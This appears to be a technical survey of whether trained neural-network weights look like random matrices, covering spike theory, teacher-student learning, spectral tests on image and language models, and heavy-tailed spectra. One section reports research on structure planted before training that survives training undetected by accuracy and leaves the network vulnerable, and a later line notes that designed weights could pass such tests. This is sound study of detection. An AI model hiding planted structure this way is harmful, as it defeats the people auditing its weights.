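Kernel models also tend to perform worse than finite networks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) found that they do worse even when feature learning is switched off in the finite network, and that an infinite-width limit based on the Adam optimiser closes the gap. A kernel model can select what it needs from an infinite supply of random features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) goes further, arguing that the features of lazy networks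 do change during training and are made up of vanishingly small contributions from many neurons. Even if that is right, examining the neurons one at a time would show only noise.

The word vectors are more direct evidence because they show that the features themselves changed. But they come from a small model and don't establish how far each layer of a large language model moves from its initialisation.

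### The first step adds a spike

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out what one step of gradient descent does to the hidden weights of the network above. They made the output weights much smaller, with variance 1/N, to allow feature learning, and wrote them a_j. The inputs have d independent standard Gaussian entries and the initial hidden weights have variance 1/d. The number of examples n, the input dimension d and the width N are all large and of comparable size. With learning rate η, the first step changes the weights of neuron j by

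Δw_j = (η/n) a_j × the sum over examples i of (y_i − f(x_i)) σ′(w_j·x_i) x_i,

where y_i is the correct output for x_i. Two approximations simplify this:

1. The network's initial output is close to zero, so y_i − f(x_i) is close to y_i.
2. The slope σ′(w_j·x_i) varies, but it has the same average μ₁ for every neuron (0.61 for tanh), and the deviations from this average largely cancel.

What remains is

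Δw_j ≈ ημ₁ a_j g, with g = (y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n)/n.

Every neuron moves along the same direction g, by an amount proportional to its output weight. The update to the whole matrix is therefore approximately ημ₁gaᵀ, a rank-one spike. Ba and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of the remainder is of order (log n)²/√n times that of the full update.

In this setting, the first training step is a form of planting. The previous section's formulas assume that the spike is independent of the noise, and the first step nearly satisfies this because g depends only on the data and a is drawn separately from W₀.

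For Gaussian inputs, g points towards the linear part of the target function, with some sampling noise. Suppose the target is y = β·x with β of length 1, N = d, and there are n = 4d examples. The squared length of g is then about 1 + d/n = 1.25, so for tanh and learning rate η, the spike has strength 0.68η. The spike becomes visible when its strength exceeds 1, which happens at η ≈ 1.5. With η = 1, the singular values look like those of pure noise. With η = 3, the largest is 2.52, above the bulk, which ends at 2, and its direction has a squared overlap of 0.61 with β.

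A visible spike need not contain anything useful. Suppose the target is |x₁|, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. This function has no linear part, so g is only sampling noise. With n = d and η = 3, the top singular value is still 2.37, but the spike's direction reflects only which examples were in the dataset.

Even an informative spike may add little to what the network can do. Ba and colleagues retrained the output weights after the first step and measured the error on new inputs. When η stays fixed as the network grows, the step improves on random features if the target has a linear part, but the network still can't beat the best linear function of the inputs. To do better, η has to grow like √N. A step that large changes each pre-activation by about as much as its initial size, and the network then beats every linear function for certain targets.

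The spike result also helps explain why singular values still look random after lazy training. With a fixed dataset, the largest singular value of the total update stays bounded as the hidden layer widens, but the size it needs to reach to be visible in the spectrum grows like (N/d)^(1/4).

### Several steps and several spikes

Ba and colleagues prove that, at a fixed learning rate, the hidden layer still behaves like a linear function plus noise after any fixed number of steps. Their predictions matched a simulation of 50 steps, but they found that the hidden layer can stop behaving this way after longer training.

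With large steps, one spike can lead to another. Let the target be y = x₁ + x₁x₂. The average of y times x points along x₁ only, so the first step adds weight on x₁ to neuron j in proportion to a_j. The slope of the neuron's activation function now varies with x₁. In the second step, the average of yσ′(w_j·x)x₂ is therefore no longer zero (unless the activation function is odd, like tanh), and neuron j gains weight on x₂ in proportion to a_j². These new weights form a second spike in the matrix, with a different direction and a different pattern across neurons.

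Dandi and colleagues analysed this staircase in 2023. When the number of examples is proportional to d, a single large step finds only one direction, but repeated steps can find several if each new direction is linked to those already learned. Moniri and colleagues showed in the same year that even one step can add several spikes to the matrix of hidden-layer outputs at intermediate learning rates. Each extra spike corresponds to a higher power of the learned direction.

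These spikes are unrelated to the initial noise, but the structure learned from a target such as y = x₁² − 1 depends on it. The leading term is zero because this target has no linear part. The next term comes from the slope's dependence on w_j·x, and it changes neuron j's weight on x₁ in proportion to the weight already there. Training therefore amplifies the neuron's random initial weight on x₁.

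The planted model then gives the wrong strength for the change, as it can for any spike aligned with the noise. For example, if training has increased every neuron's weight on x₁ by 80 per cent in a square matrix, the formula for spikes independent of the noise gives a strength of 1.5 instead of 0.8.

### Teachers, students and specialisation

Teacher-student theory describes which weights the data favour in the end. Here the teacher network has random weights, and the student network has the same architecture. If the weights have variance 1, the overlap between a student neuron w and a teacher neuron w* is w·w*/d, where d is the number of weights in each neuron. The overlap is about 1 for identical neurons and about 1/√d in size for unrelated ones. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so theorists first pair each student neuron with the teacher neuron it resembles most. Specialisation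 is the transition at which the overlaps within these pairs become clearly positive, meaning that individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons.

Whether feature learning helps depends on the amount of data. Cui and colleagues' *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) finds that kernel methods are optimal when the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension d. Feature learning starts to help at around d² examples, which is comparable to the number of weights when the width is proportional to d.

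*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani et al., 2024) solves this case for the activation function z². The teacher's output is then proportional to xᵀSx, where S is the sum of w*w*ᵀ over its neurons. Different sets of neurons can give the same S. For example, replacing w₁ and w₂ by (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 leaves S, and therefore every output, unchanged. The data can therefore determine S but not the individual neurons.

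For a network with d inputs, κd hidden neurons and no label noise, they found that perfect prediction becomes possible with (κ − κ²/2)d² examples if κ is at most 1, and with d²/2 if κ is larger. With 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, that is 375,000 examples, fewer than the 500,000 hidden weights. The student can then predict perfectly although none of its neurons matches one of the teacher's, and someone with access to its weights could still compute S by multiplying the weight matrix by its transpose.

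Maillard and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches the lowest possible error at every sample size, in the limit of large networks. In their experiments, gradient descent from a random start had about twice that error. We would expect this factor of two if gradient descent ended at a random member of the set of networks that fit the data. The teacher is another random member of that set, so the student and the teacher each differ from the average prediction by the same typical amount, and their squared differences add. Averaging the predictions of many students removes the students' contribution to the error, and in the experiments this brought the error close to the minimum.

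Most activation functions also have higher-order terms, which make individual neurons identifiable. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) predict two phases. With too little data, the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher, and its neurons have no overlap with the teacher's. With more data, the best student specialises, meaning its neurons start to overlap with the teacher's. For ReLU, a width of d/2, equal output weights and a label noise variance of 0.1, they predict the transition at about 5.54d² examples. At d = 150, the size they simulated, this is about 125,000 examples, or 11 per hidden weight. The prediction comes from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, but it agrees well with their simulations.

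Training has trouble reaching the specialised solution even when there is enough data. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), a later paper by the same group (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues), tested Adam on teachers with equal output weights. The error fell quickly and then stuck on a plateau, which was twice the best unspecialised error for ReLU and close to that error for tanh. The number of updates needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with d. Giving a ReLU student five times as many neurons as the teacher didn't make specialisation easier. It did lower the plateau from 2 to about 1.2 times the best unspecialised error, which is what averaging five separate students would achieve.

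The difficulty may depend on all the teacher's neurons being equally important. When the output weights were Gaussian, Barbier and colleagues found no clear evidence of an exponential delay. In that case, the neurons with the largest output weights need the least data to specialise, so the student can learn the teacher piece by piece.

We can learn little from this theory about whether trained weights look random. The teacher's weights are independent random numbers, so a student that copied them perfectly would also look like a random network, and cumulant propagation would work on it. Weights can therefore encode everything there is to learn about a task and still look random if the task came from a random network, but natural tasks presumably don't come from one.

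### Planted patterns and further training

In *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, Li (2025) tested whether structure planted in a network before training can be detected and whether it survives training. The method turns the network into a model of a magnetic material. Each neuron becomes a spin of +1 or −1, and each weight becomes a force that makes two spins agree or disagree. The method then draws 1,000 random configurations of the spins at each temperature and measures their average similarity. At low temperatures, configurations from trained networks were much more alike than those from random networks.

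In the main experiment, Li trained three layers of 256 neurons to give a fixed response to one random vector, then rescaled the weights to match the distribution of an ordinary initialisation. The similarity curve still distinguished this planted network from a random one. Li then trained the planted network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at two learning rates. Both versions reached similar loss and accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.001, the network became about as robust to the planted vector as a network trained from an ordinary initialisation. At 0.00001, much smaller amounts of the vector disrupted it, and its similarity curve also differed.

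Ordinary training can therefore leave a planted structure in place without any sign of it in the test accuracy. The evidence is limited to small networks. In one variant, Li planted a visible pattern in the images, but the network did not become more vulnerable, possibly because the layers that process the images altered the pattern before it reached the planted part.

Li compared the spin model with histograms of the weights, which ignore how the weights are arranged, so the experiment doesn't show that the spin model is needed to detect such patterns. If training uses only one input vector, every update to the first layer has that vector as its input direction, and the total update has rank one. The singular values of the weight matrix might therefore have revealed the pattern too.

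### Depth, natural data and weight decay

The one-step theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, each example contributes a rank-one update to every layer, formed from the layer's input and an error signal. A batch of 1,000 examples can therefore produce an update of rank 1,000, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one direction dominates in the later layers. Teacher-student theory covers some deeper networks. With two hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues find that the first layer specialises before the second, which needs more data. For three or more layers, their formulas require activation functions without linear or quadratic parts, which excludes the usual ones.

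Natural inputs distort the first spike. If the target is y = β·x and the inputs have covariance matrix C, the average of y times x is Cβ instead of β. If the target depends equally on two features with variances 100 and 1, for example, the spike points almost entirely along the first, so its direction reflects the spread of the inputs more than the task. Barbier and colleagues tested their theory on shrunken images of handwritten digits, and it predicted the errors well except when examples were scarce. But the labels came from a random teacher, so the test didn't cover natural tasks.

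Weight decay undermines the idea that a trained matrix is its initialisation plus something else. It is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, usually by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. After T steps, the share of W₀ that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ e^(−ηλT).

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, 5 per cent of the starting noise remains after 100,000 steps and about 10^(−13) of it after a million. The noise fades more slowly if the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does. Earlier updates fade in the same way, so any planted structure they added also fades unless later gradients renew it.

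The matrix may still contain noise, but from training rather than the starting weights. Each step uses a random batch of examples, which adds a random error to the update. As a crude model, suppose that every step moves each weight up or down by η at random. With the settings above, the weights would settle at a standard deviation of √(η/2λ), or about 0.04, whereas a layer with 4,096 inputs might start at 0.016. Because this noise depends on the training data and the network's own gradients, it may not be independent of the signal or have the same variance in every direction.

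An analyst who has the initial weights can avoid part of the problem by subtracting what remains of W₀. Without weight decay, this would isolate a spike of strength 0.8 that is invisible in the trained matrix. But W₀ can still influence the trained weights even when decay has removed it completely. In the example with y = x₁² − 1, a neuron with a positive output weight tends to end up with a large weight on x₁ that has the same sign as its small initial weight.

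## What the measured weights of trained networks look like

Theory doesn't settle how much of a trained weight matrix is noise and how much is learned structure. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing trained matrices with a null model, a random matrix, and treating any departure from it as learned. In image classifiers, the departures are mostly confined to a small share of each matrix. In language models, they are larger and more widespread. A matrix that matches the null model may still contain learned structure, because each test examines only some of the ways weights can be coordinated.

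### Four tests for randomness

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how the singular values of a large random matrix are distributed. If an n × m matrix (with m at most n) has independent entries, Gaussian or not, with mean 0 and variance σ², its singular values lie almost entirely between σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m). For a square matrix with variance 1/n, this range is 0 to 2, and the density at s is √(4 − s²)/π. After training, the analyst has to estimate the variance from the same singular values, so a flexible fit can hide a discrepancy with the law.

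*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) added two tests that don't require the variance. One uses the gaps between neighbouring singular values, rescaled so that the average gap is 1. In a random matrix, a gap of size s has density (πs/2)e^(−πs²/4). Neighbouring values repel each other, so only 0.8 per cent of gaps are below 0.1, compared with 9.5 per cent if the values fell independently. Almost every kind of random matrix shows this pattern, so the test is robust but easy to pass.

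The other test uses singular vectors. In a random matrix with m columns, the m entries of a singular vector look like draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√m, which physicists call the Porter-Thomas prediction. Thamm and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of a vector's entries and that of the Gaussian. With 512 entries, this gap must exceed about 0.06 for the test to reject randomness at the usual 5 per cent level, so the test detects only fairly large departures.

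These tests use little of the information in a matrix. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 weights but only 512 singular values, and the other 261,632 degrees of freedom are in the singular vectors. A matrix with the singular values of a random matrix would pass both singular-value tests, whatever its singular vectors were. The Porter-Thomas test uses the vectors, but only through a histogram of each one's entries, so its result does not depend on the order of the entries or on any relation between vectors.

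Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix into random positions provides a null model that requires fewer assumptions. It keeps all the weights but destroys their arrangement. A feature came from the arrangement if shuffling removes it, and from the weight values otherwise.

### Image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues tested small networks they had trained on CIFAR-10, along with the dense layers of AlexNet and VGG, two older classifiers trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, most singular values of the second hidden layer still followed a Marchenko-Pastur curve after training, though a few larger ones fell outside it. They fitted the curve's upper edge and variance separately, which makes a good fit easier to get. The gaps between singular values were consistent with those of a random matrix in all 22 layers they tested. Most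 singular vectors were also consistent with a random matrix, and the exceptions belonged mainly to the largest singular values.

That is roughly what a planted model with several spikes predicts. But the same study also shows that a layer can pass every test for randomness and still have learned something. The researchers trained a network lazily, so that its weights barely moved. Its second hidden layer looked random in every test, yet restoring that layer's starting weights reduced the network's accuracy on new images from 50.4 to 42.3 per cent. Subtracting the starting weights from the trained ones made the change visible, as a noise-like bulk plus a few strong directions.

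How many values lie outside the bulk depends on the task as well as the network. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, trained the same designs on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They counted singular values above the Marchenko-Pastur edge, with an allowance for the random fluctuations of finite matrices:

| Layer | Singular values | Above the edge, digits | Above the edge, CIFAR-10 |
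|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, first layer | 1,024 | 51 | 226 |
| Simple network, second layer | 512 | 20 | 95 |
| Simple network, third layer | 350 | 10 | 61 |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 576 | 42 | 85 |
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| AlexNet, second dense layer | 4,096 | 11 | 10 |

The simple network has four to six times as many outliers on photographs as on digits. AlexNet's dense layers have close to 10 on both datasets. Each dataset has 10 classes, so these layers may have learned about one direction per class. The planted model is a natural description of a matrix with 10 spikes among 4,096 values, but much less so of one with 226 among 1,024, because its formulas assume that the number of spikes stays fixed as the matrix grows.

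Nishikawa and colleagues also set every value below the edge to zero in all layers of a third network, LeNet, and it still classified 76.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In networks like these, accuracy depends mostly on the spikes. However, they had deliberately chosen designs for which earlier tests had rejected a heavy-tailed spectrum, so their sample favours the bulk-with-spikes picture.

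Layers within one network can also differ greatly in how random they look. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) shows two matrices from the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In one, 99.73 per cent of the singular values lie in the bulk and the fit to the Marchenko-Pastur distribution is almost perfect, while in the other only 73 per cent do and the fit is poor.

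They then used the fitted edge to decide which weights to remove. The intact model classified 85.11 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. After they set half the weights to zero and briefly retrained the model, accuracy was 81.67 per cent when they removed the smallest weights and 82.57 per cent when they used the edge directly. Their best method, which uses the edge only as a guide to how much to remove from each layer and restores the weights that turn out to matter, reached 83.37 per cent. The edge is therefore useful for deciding where to remove weights, but Berlyand and colleagues do not claim that everything below it is noise, and they found direct removal too crude for modern transformers.

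### Language models and small singular values

A transformer layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. In the attention part, query and key matrices determine which words influence each other, a value matrix determines what passes between them, and an output matrix returns the result. The feedforward part has an up-projection, which maps the signal to a longer list of numbers, and a down-projection, which maps it back to the original length.

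Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, examined weight matrices from BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, three language models of increasing size. Query matrices had many singular values above the bulk in all three models, while the singular values of attention-output matrices stayed close to the Marchenko-Pastur law. Several feedforward matrices also had singular values below the bulk.

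To check whether the outliers reflected anything learned, they compared each input-side singular vector with the principal directions of the layer's inputs. In a BERT up-projection with 768 input dimensions, vectors from both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5 with one of those directions, while a random vector's largest overlap would be about 0.12. Vectors from the middle of the spectrum had much smaller overlaps. An attention-output matrix from Pythia, whose singular values all lay within the bulk, showed no significant overlap.

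Singular values can fall below the bulk only if its lower edge is above zero, which is the case for rectangular matrices but not square ones. A 3,072 × 768 matrix with entry variance 1/3,072 has a bulk from 0.5 to 1.5. A singular value of 0.2 would be far below that range, and the layer would shrink inputs along the corresponding direction to a fifth of their length.

A planted spike can't explain singular values below the bulk. Extending the earlier threshold calculation to rectangular matrices gives no solution there for any spike strength. A few spikes that are independent of the noise can push singular values out of the top of the bulk but never out of the bottom. To make a layer respond only weakly to a direction b, training has to subtract most of Wb, where W is the existing weight matrix, so the learned change depends on W. Outliers below the bulk are therefore evidence that the learned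 change was correlated with the noise, or that training reshaped the bulk as a whole.

In a middle layer of Pythia, the directions with the largest singular values had begun to align with the inputs by training step 1,000 in every type of matrix. In the down-projection, the directions with the smallest singular values began to align only late in training. The attention-output matrix later lost much of its early alignment, so a matrix that looks random at the end of training may not have stayed near its starting point throughout.

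### How the threshold affects the count

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outlying singular values in the attention matrices of 11 transformers, from BERT to LLaMA-3-8B. They classified 33 to 39 per cent of the singular values in square matrices as outliers. The threshold for counting a singular value as an outlier explains much of the apparent conflict with the finding that attention-output matrices look nearly random.

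They estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For square noise with variance 1/n, the median squared singular value is 0.65, so the estimate is 0.33/n, a third of the true variance. The standard formula for the edge then gives a cutoff of 1.14 instead of 2, and 31 per cent of the singular values in pure noise lie above 1.14. The reported 33 to 39 per cent is only slightly higher.

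The sizes of the flagged values are more informative. In pure noise, the values above this cutoff would account for 72 per cent of the sum of squared weights. In LLaMA-2-7B, they account for 88 per cent in query matrices and 79 per cent in value matrices. Query matrices thus depart from noise more strongly than value matrices, as Staats and colleagues' results suggest.

The same correction changes another of the study's conclusions. In LLaMA-3-8B, several query heads share keys and values, which shrinks the value matrix to 1,024 × 4,096. It has 219 outliers per layer, against 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B, and Dewage and colleagues conclude that sharing makes the value matrix less structured. The outliers make up 34 per cent of all singular values in LLaMA-2-7B and 21 per cent in LLaMA-3-8B, but the cutoff would flag 31 and about 13 per cent in pure noise of the same shapes. The excess over noise is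 therefore larger in LLaMA-3-8B, so the counts don't show that its value matrices are less structured.

### What happens when parts of the spectrum are removed

Removal experiments test whether a network still works without some of its singular values. Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size and deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type. Deleting the largest values always made the model much worse at predicting text. In the up- and down-projections, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting a group from the middle, even though it changed the weights less.

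Deleting BERT's smallest singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions barely changed its accuracy, but deleting the same values after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning stores much of what it adds in the small singular values. Another possible explanation is that a model can compensate for the loss if training continues after the deletion. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

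Dewage and colleagues deleted all the outliers from Mistral-7B, about a third of the singular values in its attention matrices. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 62.7 to 26.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In LLaMA-2-7B they deleted the same number of singular values as there were outliers, but took them from below the outlier cutoff. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, fell only from 76.0 to 71.0 per cent, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 45.8 to 32.9 per cent, a loss of more than half the model's margin over guessing.

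The comparison is uneven, because the two deletions come from different models and large singular values account for more of the weights' total size. Still, the losses on MMLU are hard to explain if the bulk is irrelevant noise. The largest loss was in LLaMA-3-8B, where deleting about a fifth of the singular values in the value matrices, all below the cutoff, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66.0 to 25.4 per cent.

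This does not necessarily mean that the bulk contains learned structure, as another experiment by Staats and colleagues shows. They trained an image classifier with its first two hidden layers frozen at their random starting weights, and it reached 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they deleted singular values amounting to 80 per cent of the total in the frozen layers, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. In an ordinary network with the same design, it fell only from 53.5 to 50 per cent.

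The network depended on the frozen layers even though their weights were random, because the later layers had been trained to use those particular values. Removing a component therefore shows whether a network depends on it, but not whether training shaped it.

### Learning that leaves the singular values unchanged

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) took general-purpose language models from the OLMo 2 family, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and continued training them on a specialised domain, such as mathematics or code. The models improved in the new domain, but the singular values of their weight matrices hardly changed. The researchers then restored the old singular values, keeping the new singular vectors, and found no change in quality.

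All the useful changes from this stage of training were therefore in the singular vectors, and comparing the singular values before and after would not reveal them. Much of the update was unnecessary, since deleting up to half of its singular values, smallest first, caused no significant loss.

Tests that combine all the singular values into one number can also miss structure that an ordinary plot would show. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used an entropy borrowed from quantum physics to study how fine-tuning changes Llama models. For a random matrix, this entropy follows a known curve. The curve for fine-tuning updates dips in the middle, but in the value matrix the dip almost disappeared as full fine-tuning went on. The update may still have had structure that the entropy missed. In a 1,000 × 1,000 noise matrix,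 a spike of strength 2 is easy to see in a plot of the singular values, but it changes the entropy of their squares by only about 0.05 per cent.

### The dispute over heavy tails

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney described trained matrices differently in work published in 2021. In their account, called heavy-tailed self-regularisation, the spectrum of a well-trained layer has a long tail rather than a bulk with a few separate spikes. In this tail, the density of squared singular values λ falls off as a power law, λ^(−α). The number of values above 10λ is one tenth of the number above λ when α = 2, and one thousandth when α = 4.

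The exponent α is used to measure quality without data. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), values above about 5 or 6 indicate a layer that is still close to random, values between 2 and 5 or 6 indicate useful correlations, and values below 2 indicate overfitting. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) present a theory meant to explain why α = 2, which it treats as the boundary between generalising and overfitting, should be ideal. They call the theory semi-empirical because it combines a derivation from statistical mechanics with measured spectra.

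Thamm and colleagues tested the power law directly. If the tail followed one, the estimated exponent would be the same wherever in the tail they measured it, but in most of the layers they plotted, it kept changing. They also ran formal tests on layers from four networks. The tests rejected a power law in five of the eight layers, and in a sixth, a power law with a cutoff fitted better than a pure one. They concluded that the exponent is a useful summary of a spectrum but usually not a real property of its tail.

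Both sides could be partly right, because the tails cover a narrow range. If 50 singular values lie in the tail and α is 4, the largest λ in the tail is typically only about four times the smallest, and many curves resemble a power law over that range. An exponent fitted to the wrong curve can still track how far the spectrum has spread beyond the bulk, which may be why it correlates with quality. But the claim that α = 2 has a special meaning depends on the tail being a power law.

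Results from newer language models don't settle the dispute between the two descriptions. Borodin and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on between 20 and 400 billion tokens (pieces of text). After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads had a power-law tail. From 100 billion tokens onwards, they had separate outliers and several narrow peaks, and fitted neither the Marchenko-Pastur law nor a power law. The spectra of the feedforward layers stayed closer to a power law, but the fit got worse as training continued and the models improved.

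A spectrum with several peaks doesn't match the standard planted model, whose spectrum is a bulk with a few spikes. It also doesn't match a matrix of independent heavy-tailed entries, which would still be a random instance.

### Shuffled matrices and late overfitting

In grokking, a network fits its training examples quickly but does well on new ones only much later. Prakash and Martin continued training long after that point and found that accuracy on new examples can fall again. They trained one network, with layers 200 neurons wide, on 1,000 handwritten digits for up to ten million steps. Its accuracy on new digits eventually fell to about 50 per cent, while its accuracy on the training digits stayed almost perfect.

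Prakash and Martin tracked the power-law exponent through these phases. Averaged over two layers, it was 4.0 before the network generalised, 2.9 at the end of the successful phase and 1.1 after the collapse. The fall below 2 fits the theory, but 2.9 fits less well because the theory predicts an exponent near 2 when the network generalises best. In a second network, trained on modular addition, the exponent rose above 2 during the collapse instead of falling, although the researchers warn that the fits for this network were unreliable.

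A later paper, Prakash and Martin (2026), *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, relies on shuffling instead. They shuffle the entries of each layer's weight matrix, fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to the result and count the singular values well beyond its edge, which they call correlation traps. The digit network had no traps before or while it generalised, but its first layer had nine after the collapse. Trap counts also rose as accuracy fell in the modular addition network and in a small GPT-2-style transformer.

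Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights, so a trap can only reflect their values. A nonzero average weight could produce a trap, because it adds a spike whose entries are all equal to the shuffled matrix. A few very large weights could also produce one. In a 200 × 200 matrix, a single weight more than about 14 times the typical size is enough to create a visible spike.

Prakash and Martin tested both explanations at one checkpoint after the collapse, where they counted 38.2 traps on average over 50 shuffles. Subtracting each layer's mean reduced the average to 36.4. Setting the largest weights in each layer to zero, one for each trap, reduced it to 22.8. The remaining traps most likely come from the next largest weights, since shuffling preserves only the values of the weights and not their arrangement. Prakash and Martin instead take the result as evidence that traps are more complicated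 than single large weights.

Traps may still be a useful warning sign. When the researchers removed traps while continuing training, accuracy on new digits rose from 50.3 to 64.5 per cent. It reached only 50.8 per cent with no intervention and 58.9 per cent when they edited the largest weights instead. Removing a single trap could help, do harm or make no difference. The researchers also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but did not test how the traps affect the models' behaviour.

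The individual weights of large models also seem to have a heavy-tailed distribution. Dewage and colleagues set to zero every entry of LLaMA-3-8B's query matrices that was more than four standard deviations from zero. These 883,337 entries were about 0.16 per cent of the query weights, 26 times as many as a Gaussian distribution would give. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.0 to 48.8 per cent. The weights of large models are therefore not close to Gaussian in this respect, even where their singular values resemble those of noise.

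### Individual neurons

Multiplying a weight matrix by any rotation leaves its singular values unchanged, even though each new neuron is a mixture of the old ones. A layer whose neurons each respond to one recognisable concept could therefore have the same singular values as a layer whose neurons each respond to a mixture of hundreds.

Rotating a matrix of independent Gaussian weights gives another equally likely matrix, so nothing in such weights would make individual neurons line up with concepts. If neurons in trained networks do line up with concepts, the networks depart from the random regime in a way that no test based on singular values could detect.

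Some neurons in trained networks respond to a single concept, such as the well-documented neurons in image classifiers that detect curves. Many others respond to several unrelated concepts, so the match between neurons and concepts is only partial.

A neuron can have a clear function even if its weights are mostly noise. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 input weights that form a random vector of length 1, and training adds a component of length 0.5 along the direction of one concept. Noise then makes up 80 per cent of the sum of squared weights. If ordinary inputs have variance 1 in every direction and the concept adds 10 in its own direction, the neuron's response rises by about 5 when the concept is present, while ordinary inputs make it vary with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The neuron therefore detects the concept cleanly, even though a histogram of its weights would look Gaussian.

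The weights also tend to be larger at particular coordinates. Transformer layers all read from and add to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Dewage and colleagues looked for positions in this list where the overall size of the weights was more than four standard deviations above the average position. In LLaMA-2-7B, position 1,512 passed this threshold in the attention-output matrix of all 32 layers. If the weights were independent Gaussians, the same position would essentially never pass it so consistently.

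Position 1,512 may not represent a concept, because the Adam optimiser adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so training can favour some coordinates for reasons unrelated to meaning. Curve detectors are better evidence for meaningful structure because researchers identify them by what they respond to. However, judging what a neuron detects involves interpretation that a spectral test does not.

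### What a noise-like bulk may contain

A bulk that follows the Marchenko-Pastur law could be left over from initialisation. This is the most likely explanation for the small networks with 512 neurons per layer in Thamm and colleagues' study, because those networks were trained without weight decay, so the starting noise never faded. This explanation is unlikely for a model whose weight decay has erased nearly all of its starting weights.

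The bulk could also be noise from training itself, which the standard tests handle badly because they assume that all entries have the same variance. Suppose half the neurons in a square layer have weights twice as large as the other half, but all the weights are independent and their average variance is still 1/n. The bulk then extends to 2.21 instead of 2, and a test based on the usual edge would count anything between those values as structure. Moderate outliers may therefore be noise, and a good fit may still miss real structure.

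Finally, the bulk could contain structure that the tests can't detect. The lazily trained layer looked random but accounted for eight points of accuracy, and the OLMo models gained new skills while their singular values stayed the same. As with quiet planting, even much stronger tests could miss the structure if someone had designed the weights to pass them.

Subtracting the starting weights helps to separate these cases. An analyst who doesn't have them can replace the bulk with fresh noise that has the same statistics and check whether the network still works. If it does, the particular numbers in the bulk don't matter, but a failure would be ambiguous. The classifier with frozen random layers would also fail, because its later layers adapted to one specific draw. A fair test has to redraw the layers in order and let each one adjust to the redrawn layer before it.

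## Describing a trained network as a typical draw from a structured distribution

Trained weights are extremely unlikely under independent Gaussians, but they could be a typical draw from another distribution, such as one with more variance in some directions than in others. If an analyst could write that distribution down and calculate with it, methods designed for random networks might also work on trained ones.

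### Separating structure from chance

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object, mixes structure with chance. A long string of coin flips has nearly the highest complexity possible, although there is nothing to learn about it except that it is random. Sophistication counts only the structure. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* traces the idea to Kolmogorov, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version of the definition. The sophistication of a string x is the smallest value of K(S) among all sets S that contain x and satisfy

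K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c.

Here K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set S, |S| is the number of strings in it, K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S, and c is a small constant. The condition means that, given S, no description of x is much shorter than its position in the list. In that case x is a typical member of S.

In an example adapted from Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a string of 1,000 bits has 0 in every odd position and coin flips in the even ones. It is very atypical as a draw from all 1,000-bit strings, since coin flips would put zeros in all the odd positions with probability 2^(−500). But it is a typical member of the set of strings with zeros in those positions. A very short program lists that set, and another 500 bits give the string's position in it, so the string's complexity is about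 500 bits but its sophistication is very small.

Suppose that 333 of the 500 even positions contain a 1. The string is no longer typical of that set, because nearly all members have about 250 ones. Adding the number of ones to the description takes at most 9 bits and reduces the bits needed to identify the string within the set from 500 to 455. An analyst could improve a proposed distribution over weights in the same way, by adding any regularity that the actual weights have and typical draws lack.

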